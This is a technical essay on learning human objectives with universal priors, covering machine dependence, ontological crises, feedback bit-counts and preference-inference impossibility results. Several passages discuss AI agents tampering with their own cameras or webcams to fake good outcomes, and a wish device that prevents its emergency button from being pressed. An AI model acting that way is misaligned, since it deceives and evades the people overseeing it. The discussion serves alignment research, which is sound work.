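One way to exclude bad machines is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This excludes Müller's modified machine, because an ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. The requirement works less well against dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with an interpreter of at most seven bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can be short if the policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

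Müller tried to do without a reference machine. Suppose we feed random bits to a universal computer one at a time. After each bit, the way it would respond to the rest of the input defines a new computer, so the bits produce a random walk among computers, which we restrict to universal ones. The long-run share of time that the walk spends at each computer would be a natural weight for it. Computers that are hard to imitate, such as the one with the million-bit string built in, would get little weight.

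No such long-run shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal computers in which computer number i leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. A walk starting at the first computer has at least a 0.288 probability of staying on this chain forever, so it may never return to where it began. The shares do exist for some smaller sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set. If one set works, so does any set we get by computably relabelling all its outputs.

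Müller interprets relabelling as renaming what the strings describe. A physicist can record the state of a gas by listing the positions of the particles before their velocities or after them. Both records contain the same information, but they are different strings and can have different complexities. For this reason, Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Theorems about inferring the preferences of irrational people avoid the difficulty by assuming a reasonable language, in which simple operations have short programs.

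### Convergence or computability

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that the choice of machine matters only at first. Each universal prior gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. A classical theorem on Bayesian learning then implies that the predictions of any two universal priors converge, except on records that together have probability zero under those priors. Defenders can also reply that, although the prior is incomputable, computers can approximate it.

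The two replies conflict, because approximations do not have to converge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior over infinite sequences of bits gives probability zero to some computable sequence. We can construct this sequence by computing which bit is more probable under the prior at each step and writing down the other one. If the prior is computable, so is the sequence. The prior never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above one half, but if the whole sequence had positive probability, those probabilities would eventually have to approach one.

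Two approximations can therefore rule out different sequences. If one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but someone would have to decide in advance which patterns to exclude, a choice that a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

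A defender could still treat the approximations as estimates of an exact prior that the agent holds but cannot calculate. It is unclear what it would mean for a physical agent to hold such a prior, since everything it does follows from computable steps. A more practical defence is that every Bayesian method needs a prior, and that interpreters between ordinary programming languages are short compared with a large body of data. This seems right for predicting feedback when there is plenty of it. It helps less with objectives, because two priors can agree about all future feedback while favouring different objectives.

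With a prior truncated at 20 bits, even a small change of machine can change which objectives the prior includes. The objective "price and time together, but no departure before eight" is just short enough to be included, but it is excluded on a machine where it takes 21 bits.

### What a utility program reads

A designer who takes a universal prior over utility programs also has to decide what those programs receive as input. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* notes that for a utility function meant to apply to any possible universe, it is not obvious what kind of mathematical object this should be. The designer also needs a way to calculate how probable a human choice is under each program. The Boltzmann model requires a utility for each option a that the person faces. If the program reads something else, such as camera images, the agent has to predict the input that would follow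 from each option and take the average:

u(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) u(x)

where x runs over the possible inputs. The likelihood of a choice therefore depends on a model of the world as well as on the objective. Strictly, P should represent the person's own expectations, since a traveller who heads for a cancelled train does not want to be stranded at the station.

The input could be the agent's sensor history, as it is for AIXI and for the agent with general utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter describe. This format has the advantage of staying the same when the agent changes its theory of the world. But *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) finds it unsatisfactory, because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those effects. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent that wants to see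 pictures of diamonds can take control of its own webcam. The format also makes it harder to learn from people's choices. If the agent's only camera faces the front door, nothing a person does in the kitchen changes the sensor history. Every objective then gives the person's options in the kitchen equal utility, so the agent learns nothing from which one the person chooses.

A program that reads sensor histories can contain its own method for working out what is happening in the world, so it need not value the sensor readings themselves. But it has to give the same utility to any two worlds that produce the same history.

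The input could instead be a physical state, such as the positions of all atoms. The agent can then value things that no sensor detects, but the designer has to know what kind of physics the programs should be written for.

The programs could instead read a model of the world that the agent has learned. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for plans with good-looking results. Some of these plans tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering even though the predicted images look fine, and a utility program could use this information if it could find it. But the hypotheses of a universal prior can be any programs that predict the data, and *Ontology identification* argues that there is no general rule for getting from such a program to a statement about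 diamonds.

### Ontological crises

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world. De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent replaces its ontology and its objective no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms, it has to work out what the objective now refers to.

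De Blanc proposes a way to translate the objective for models with a finite number of hidden states. Such a model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. A map φ assigns to every state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of a state is the average of the old utilities under this distribution. A second map, ψ, translates from the old model to the new. De Blanc chooses both maps so that either model can stand in for the other as well as possible, by minimising

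Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here Tˣ is the table of transition probabilities for action x, A is the table of observation probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. D adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the columns of two tables. In the first term, for instance, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's direct prediction.

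In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several candidate maps between the new model and the old one. The best map matches each end with the same end in the old model, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct.

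The same map gives a more debatable answer for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, it would now give utility 1 to the fourth of the five cells and 0.496 to the middle one. The 0.496 comes from the structure of the two models, not from anyone's judgment of what the middle cell is worth, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on that structure. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. It also does not cover continuous models or changes to the agent's sensors.

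### Finding the old objective in a new model

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, shows what can happen when the translation fails. Programmers train a system to produce diamond, using examples labelled by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later adopts a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it cannot find any carbon atoms in this model, every outcome there looks equally good. Even if it gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9999%, its choices will then depend entirely on the remaining 0.0001%, in which carbon atoms exist somewhere as basic objects.

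The system may also keep the old ontology and explain the new evidence in its terms. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. After quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that still fits its observations is a giant computer made of atoms that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to affect the amount of diamond in the universe around that computer. The problem can arise long before the agent discovers new physics, because it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

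Soares suggests that whenever the system finds a better model, it could go back to its original data and work out again what the labels referred to. To do this, a Bayesian value learner would keep the full record of human choices and recalculate the likelihood of each choice under objectives written for the new model. A broad class of such objectives includes "count the nuclei with six protons that have the right bonds". Soares considers the approach promising but far from a formal method.

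Labels made under the old model also leave some questions open in the new one. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and labels that programmers wrote before they knew about neutrons don't settle whether it counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. A prior over programs will give an answer in such cases, but the answer depends on which rule happens to be shorter. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, says that a car in a new colour is plainly still a car, but that it isn't clear what to do when the ontology changes drastically.

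### How the input format changes the prior

The input format also affects which objectives have short programs. The table compares the objective that the camera shows a diamond with the objective that a diamond exists. The program lengths are invented, but the reasons they differ apply generally.

| What the program reads | Camera shows a diamond | A diamond exists | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
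| Sensor history | 50 bits | 5,050 bits | 2^5,000 to 1 for the picture |
| Positions of atoms | 3,000 bits | 100 bits | 2^2,900 to 1 for the diamond |
| World model with numbered categories | 60 bits | 20 bits | 2^40 to 1 for the diamond |

A program that reads camera images can recognise a picture of a diamond directly, but to estimate whether a diamond exists, it also needs a way to infer the state of the world from images. A program that reads the positions of atoms can count carbon atoms with the right bonds, but to value the picture, it has to locate the camera and calculate what light falls on it. If the world model already has a numbered category for diamonds, the program only has to specify its number, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million categories.

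While the camera works, the two objectives may predict the same feedback, so the prior odds remain unchanged. The agent's preference between a real diamond and a picture of one then depends on the format its designer chose.

The invariance theorem helps only partly here. If a program can calculate one format from another, its length limits how much longer any objective can become, just as the length of an interpreter does. A program could calculate the camera image from the positions of the atoms, but not the positions from the image, because many arrangements of atoms produce the same image.

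A designer could put all three formats into one prior and use two bits of each program to identify its format. Most of each objective's weight would then come from its shortest version, which takes 22 bits for the diamond and 52 for the picture. But this depends on a world model with readable categories, which arbitrary predictive programs do not provide. *Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses about the world to a language of objects, causes and categories. Hypotheses in such a language could still explain every computable sequence of observations, though some might simulate an unreadable program inside a readable one.

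If the categories are not readable, the program for the diamond has to include a translator for the whole world model. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises this difficulty for systems that learn to report the information a predictor contains. A strong preference for simplicity may rule out the honest translator, because that translator has to interpret a very large and sophisticated predictor.

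## How much feedback a complex objective needs

An agent with a universal prior learns its objective from people's answers, and each answer contains only a little information. The longer the program for the true objective, the more answers the agent needs, unless much of the program describes things the agent already knows.

### Counting bits

Suppose the true objective starts with a probability of 2^−K. A person's yes-or-no answer about whether plan A is better than plan B gives the agent at most one bit of information on average. The agent learns most from a comparison that splits the remaining objectives into two equally probable sets. The answer eliminates one set and doubles the probability of the true objective, so K such answers raise it from 2^−K to one. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* mentions this halving as a limit that applies even to machines that learn from far less evidence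 than people need.

An agent can get lucky and need only one answer, if it asks whether a particular objective is the right one and the answer is yes. But there are only 2^n possible sequences of n yes-or-no answers, and each sequence leaves at most one objective with a probability above one half. If there are 2^K equally probable objectives, K − 10 answers can therefore single out at most one in 1,024 of them.

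Errors raise the number. Suppose that the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. If the comparison splits the objectives evenly, the agent expects either answer with probability 0.5, while the true objective gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. A correct answer multiplies the probability of the true objective by 1.8, a gain of 0.85 bits. A wrong answer divides it by five, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is

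0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

If answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong with probability p, information theory limits each answer to an average of 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, however the questions are chosen.

| Wrong answers | Bits per comparison | Comparisons for 10,000 bits | Comparisons for a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
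| 10% | 0.53 | 19,000 | 1.9 million |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53,000 | 5.3 million |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344,000 | 34 million |

At 30 seconds each, 1.9 million comparisons would take one person almost eight years of full-time work. A company could pay people to make that many comparisons, but a single user could not make them alone.

Since a universal prior includes objectives of every length, no fixed number of comparisons is enough for all of them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) reduces the question of whether an agent can learn to satisfy an unknown reward function to whether it can learn the pairwise comparisons that the possible reward functions imply. The hard cases in its proof are families of independent preferences, where knowing the answer for one pair doesn't help predict the answer for another. Computable objectives include such families of every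 finite size.

A learner that considers a smaller class of reward functions needs less data, but the class may not contain the true one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on the loss of any reward learner. The bound has one term for scarce data and another for a true reward function outside the learner's class, and more data reduces only the first. A universal class removes the second term for every computable objective, but the learner must then search longer among the alternatives.

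### Why real comparisons carry less

Few real comparisons split the remaining objectives evenly. If the agent is already 95% sure of the answer, even a person who never makes mistakes provides only 0.29 bits on average.

Ranking 100 options takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, of information. A good sorting method, which chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, needs fewer than 600 comparisons. If the pairs are picked at random, the agent can be certain of the full order only after it has seen all 99 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which takes about 26,000 comparisons on average. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that sorting requires immediate answers and consistent preferences, and developers who collect comparisons in batches may have neither.

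Close comparisons are also less informative. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a comparison between two plans that differ by one unit carries at most 0.16 bits. If they differ by a tenth of a unit, the person picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, and the comparison carries at most 0.0018 bits. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a guarantee for the share of pairs that a learned reward function puts in the right order. For any threshold k, this share is at least the share of pairs that truly differ by k or more, minus an error term proportional to

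1 / (k² λ)

The error term shrinks as the data grow. The factor λ measures how well the comparisons connect the options. If people compare trains only with trains and meals only with meals, no amount of data will show whether a good meal makes up for a slow train. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies how the margins and λ change when developers select the best of several candidates for each comparison. Developers therefore have some control over which pairs people compare.

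When people give feedback by picking a favourite from a longer list, the data contain little information about options that are rarely picked. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of choices needed to learn the full ranking grows at least in proportion to 1/P, where P is the smallest probability of any option being picked. An agent that mostly sees people choose good outcomes will be slow to learn how bad outcomes compare with one another, which it may need to know in an emergency.

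People may also fail to notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets β in the Boltzmann model vary from one comparison to the next, as a measure of how much attention the person pays to the relevant difference. A nearly even split of answers can then mean that two options are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way most people overlook. Suppose the agent wants to know whether A is better than B by δ or worse by δ, with an error probability of at most α. Xing shows that it needs at least

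4 (1 − 2α)² / (β² δ²)

comparisons. With δ = 1 and α = 5%, this is 4 comparisons at β = 1, 324 at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01. A few careful judgements can therefore be worth more than thousands of hasty ones.

If the agent wrongly assumes the same β everywhere, extra data may not help. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, and a majority prefers the better option in every pair. The majority for B over C is much larger than the other two because that difference is easier to see. A standard model fitted to unlimited data of this kind ranks B above A. Xing looked for this problem in 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles that no single scale of quality can reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The effect seems real but small,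 a loss of about 0.0013 bits per comparison, and Xing notes that pooling different people and questions could also produce it.

### The dispute over the complexity of human values

The million bits in the table are only an illustration. Nobody has measured K for human values, and estimates depend on what counts as a description of those values.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues that K is large. He imagines a device that brings about any physical outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user wishes for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user also cares about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and he argues that the list of conditions would have to grow until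 it contained an entire human morality. A finite message could describe all of a person's judgements, but he sees no reason to expect a short one. He returned to the subject in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, from life and health to beauty and friendship. The entry claims that this list does not fit into one page of Python code, although proving this would first require a theory of what makes something valuable. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) support the same conclusion with findings from psychology and neuroscience. A commentary from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, questions whether these findings strengthen the argument, because evidence that people choose inconsistently may show only that their choices are a poor guide to what they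 value.

Even if all this is right, the argument excludes only small values of K. A page of 3,000 characters contains at most 24,000 bits, so K could still be 50,000 or five billion.

Biology gives a rough upper limit on how much feedback is needed. If a person's values result from genes and experience, a program could in principle reconstruct them from a record of both. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 6.2 billion bits. If a person also took in ten relevant bits every waking second for 30 years, experience would add about 6.3 billion. If 10% of comparisons were wrong, conveying the total would take more than 23 billion of them. But most of the genome has nothing to do with values, and much of it is repetitive, so the real figure could be far lower. The program would also have to describe the cell that contains the genome, which this limit leaves out.

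### Complexity given a model of the world

Much of a program for human values would describe people, and a capable agent will learn about people anyway. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(u | w) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the objective u when it receives w as an input. Here w is the agent's model of the world. Up to a small constant,

K(u) ≤ K(w) + K(u | w)

because a program can first produce w and then use it to produce u. An agent that already has w can use the prior 2^−K(u | w), suitably normalised. Its human feedback then has to supply only K(u | w) bits. If a million-bit objective needs only 10,000 bits given w, the number of comparisons at a 10% error rate falls from 1.9 million to 19,000. The agent still has to learn w, but it can do so from text and video that people made for other purposes.

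Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something similar for language models. They defined a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and they considered programs that can use a trained model's weights. They looked for short programs that reach the score, because the length of any such program is an upper bound on the complexity. Some of these programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or a small set of additional weights.

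A program of 4,358 bits raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to 72% on school mathematics problems. None of the three models tested got above 30% without such a program. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits were enough to improve a smaller model greatly. The best results on following instructions required a little over ten million bits, and one model's mathematics score kept improving up to about 50 billion bits. After the developers had trained the models further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, because that training had already put much of the information into the weights.

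These results make it plausible that K(u | w) is much smaller than K(u). They do not measure K(u | w) for human objectives, because the tasks have answers that a computer can check and the scores are averages over ordinary test questions. An agent searching for extreme plans would need its objective to be right in cases that such tests rarely include.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

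In 2023, the debate turned to whether language models already supply the missing bits. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that people could use its answers as an explicit value function. One commenter argued that a program that calls GPT and asks it what is good takes very few bits to write. Another replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short. Others objected that a stranger lacks context and is slow, while an agent could build directly on a language model's knowledge.

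Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that he had always expected advanced AI to predict human judgements well. In 2024 he added a note to the story of the burning building, explaining that its point is about what an AI has to want. Barnett answered that writing down a usable value function had also looked hard, and that his claim was that this part had become easier. He said he had never accused Yudkowsky of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

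The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the value learner Dewey proposed, because a short program that reads human values from w could become its objective. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger against systems whose training adjusts billions of weights without anyone explicitly choosing an objective. Such a system could contain an accurate model of human values and use it only for prediction.

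A better world model also shortens the wrong objectives. One comment on Barnett's essay argues that the complexity of the right objective matters only relative to that of its rivals, given the same world model. Suppose that, given the model, "what people would approve of" takes 15 bits to specify and "what is good for them" takes 25. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favor of approval, even if each objective would take millions of bits without the model. About four comparisons on which the two objectives disagree would offset those odds if people answered according to what is good for them, with a 10% error rate. If their answers always follow approval, no comparison will favor what is good for them over what they approve of.

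*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further than Barnett, arguing that people can now load values into a machine by writing them in English. One of its examples is constitutional AI, in which a language model generates its own training data from a list of written principles. Written principles also avoid the limit of one bit per answer. A text of 10,000 words contains very roughly 60,000 bits after compression, although many of those bits concern only the wording. Conveying 60,000 bits through comparisons with a 10% error rate would take about 113,000 comparisons. The essay describes alignment as tractable but still unsolved, because users can trick models into ignoring their values and how far those values generalise is uncertain.

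*Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* presents a more optimistic thesis, that between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural concept of goodness. If such a concept exists, K(u | w) could be very small. But developers train these models to give answers that people find good, so good answers are weak evidence about which concept produces them.

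### Errors that cannot be undone

Even if K(u | w) is small, the agent may do damage before it has received all the bits. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error in its predictions, and a similar argument limits the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the agent always chooses the option favoured by objectives with at least half of the remaining probability, and the person then correctly reports which option was better. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. The true objective keeps its original probability of 2^−K, so the agent can make at most K mistakes.

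This guarantee is useful if all mistakes are equally harmful, but it limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity. If an agent makes 10,000 mistakes while learning a 10,000-bit objective, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 63%. That falls to 1% if the chance per mistake is one in a million, but neither the prior nor the bound makes irreversible mistakes rare.

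Feedback also has to arrive in time. The device in Yudkowsky's story has an emergency button for users who regret the result, and it avoids outcomes in which someone presses the button. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button, so the device receives no sign that anything went wrong. An agent that treated the absence of complaints as approval would become more confident in its objective.

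The number of missing bits also doesn't measure how much harm their absence would cause. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a superintelligence that has almost all human values and lacks only a preference for novelty. By the count above, such an agent might be only a few dozen comparisons short of the right objective, but the page argues that the outcome would not necessarily be good.

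The agent can make some of its mistakes harmlessly by asking about plans before carrying them out. A wrong guess about a described plan wastes only the time it takes to answer a question. But the description has to include the detail that would make the plan a disaster, and the person has to notice it. If people pay so little attention to that detail that β is 0.01, even a difference of ten units takes at least 324 comparisons to detect at the 5% error level.

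## Inferring preferences when the person's rationality is unknown

All of these counts assume that the feedback model is correct. The designer still has to choose that model, even when the prior over objectives is broad. If they choose poorly, the agent can misinterpret even a complete record of someone's behaviour.

### What rational choices leave open

Some ambiguity remains even if the person makes no systematic mistakes. If a traveller always takes the best train, doubling every utility changes none of the traveller's choices. Under the Boltzmann model, choice probabilities depend only on β times the difference in utility, so a difference of 2 with β = 1 gives the same probabilities as a difference of 1 with β = 2. An agent that assumes the wrong β therefore gets the scale wrong but the order right, as long as its class of objectives includes the rescaled objective. In the earlier example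 of the person who picked A 60% of the time, the class had only two members, and the wrong β led the agent to reverse the preference. A broad class would have prevented this error by letting the agent settle on a weaker preference for A.

When choices have later consequences, the agent also has to separate the reward for a step from the value of where the step leads. Suppose a traveller can go to the coast directly or stop in a town on the way. The traveller discounts the future by a factor γ = 0.9, so a reward one step later counts 90% as much. One possible reward function gives 1 for the direct journey and 0 for each leg of the journey through the town. Another also gives 1 for the direct journey, but −90 for the leg to the town and +100 for the leg from the town to the coast. At the start, the journey through the town is worth −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0 under the second function, the same as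 under the first, so both functions lead to the same choices.

The general form of this change is potential shaping, which adds

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state. In the example, it is −100 in the town and 0 elsewhere.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains for a person who chooses with a known amount of randomness λ, which plays the role of 1/β. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

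f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and v(s) is then the total value the person expects from state s onwards. With 100 states and five actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. Behaviour fixes 400 of them, because the five probabilities in each state add up to one, and the other 100 remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with an equivalent result in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general sets of states and actions.

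Cao and colleagues also found that the agent can usually recover the reward function up to a constant if it observes two people who share that function but have different known discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. For instance, a traveller with γ = 0.95 would value the stopover at −90 + 95 = 5 under the altered function and would tend to choose it, but would still tend to go directly under the original function.

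Behaviour also reveals only the average reward of an action with an uncertain outcome. Suppose a train is on time half the time. A person who gets a reward of 1 for a punctual train and 0 for a late one values the trip at 0.5, and so does a person with those rewards reversed. Both prefer the train to a car journey worth 0.4. If a new timetable makes the train punctual 90% of the time, the trip is worth 0.9 to the first person, who should still take the train, but only 0.1 to the second, who should drive.

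Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that this problem is general. If reward can depend on an action's outcome and the probabilities of those outcomes change, then for any average reward, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average under the new probabilities. If the environment stays the same and the agent only needs to find the best policy, most of the ambiguity is harmless.

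Skalse and colleagues also compared behaviour with other kinds of evidence. If people compare short stretches of events and make errors exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. Comparisons without errors reveal less. When people make these errors, a 73% majority shows that one option is better by one unit (at β = 1), whereas unanimous, error-free choices show only which option is better. This extra information depends entirely on people making errors in the way the agent assumes.

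### Planners and reward functions

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent knows how people make errors. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

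In these terms, the feedback model is an average over planners:

P(D | R) = Σₚ P(D | R, p) P(p)

The Boltzmann model puts all the probability on one kind of planner. A designer who doesn't want to assume that the person plans this way has to supply some other prior P(p) over planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the person's entire policy, so further observation cannot help. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards then implies that, whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

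Their paper describes three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- The indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

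In addition, if a pair (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R). Given any reward function, the planner −p produces the policy that p would produce for the negative of that function, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

An example with two states and two actions is enough to show all of these. Suppose someone smokes when alone and abstains in company. A sensible interpretation might be that the person would rather not smoke at all but gives in to a craving when alone. We can represent the craving with a planner that adds 1.5 to the reward for smoking alone, then picks the action with the highest resulting reward.

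| Pair | Reward alone (smoke, abstain) | Reward in company (smoke, abstain) | What an agent maximising this reward would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | The person never smokes |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The person carries on as before |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The person abstains alone and smokes in company |
| Negated sensible | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | The person always smokes |

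All five pairs predict the same behaviour. In the sensible pair, for example, when the person is alone, smoking scores 0 + 1.5 and abstaining scores 1, so the planner picks smoking. In company there is no craving, so abstaining scores higher, 1 to 0. The negated planner reverses the sign of the rewards it receives and then makes the same calculation.

A uniform prior over planners would not help. If each of the four rewards can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 possible reward functions and four possible policies. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners return the observed policy. An agent that considers every planner equally probable therefore learns nothing about the reward function from watching the person.

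### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that giving simpler pairs more weight, as a universal prior does, doesn't solve the problem. A short program can generate the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

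To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if converting a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its negated twin, never adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program. In such a language, every compatible pair (p, R) satisfies

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c. The proof covers any c-reasonable language. That ordinary languages have a small c is an informal argument, though a plausible one, since the conversions require little more than a function call, a loop over actions or a change of sign. By the invariance theorem, a designer could still choose a strange language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program of all.

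These inequalities show that the degenerate pairs are simple, but not that the sensible pair is complex. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. They note that a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

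They also argue that a sensible pair contains information that the person's behaviour does not. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choice is rational in well-known puzzles about risk. Some people change their answer after hearing an argument. A particular division into goals and mistakes therefore also reflects who made it, and specifying that takes extra bits. This seems a stronger argument than their remaining one, that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating goals from mistakes and have not found one.

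If the conjecture is right, a universal prior makes the degenerate pairs far more probable than the sensible one. Suppose the sensible pair needs 1,000 bits more than the simplest compatible pair, and c is 100. Each degenerate pair is then at least 2^900 times as probable as the sensible one, and no observation of behaviour can change these odds.

The conjecture could be false. If people act by pursuing goals in a biased way, the shortest program for their behaviour might consist of a planner and a reward function that we would recognise. Even then, the inequality above would limit the advantage of the sensible pair over each degenerate pair to a factor of 2^c, so the outcome would at best depend on a few bits and therefore on the choice of language. The same concern applies to the agent that Potapov and Rodionov proposed. It looks for another agent's values in the shortest explanation of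 that agent's behaviour, but this explanation need not contain values that the other agent would recognise.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest even if the measure also counts running time, because running it takes hardly longer than running the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent solution in some states with the greedy solution in the rest could still meet the requirement.

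### The easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open, even without the usual practical limits on data and computation.

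Ordinary machine learning improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine has to identify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes and leave them out. The model of errors is therefore, in his words, "the main affair", and we can't tell from predictive accuracy whether it is right.

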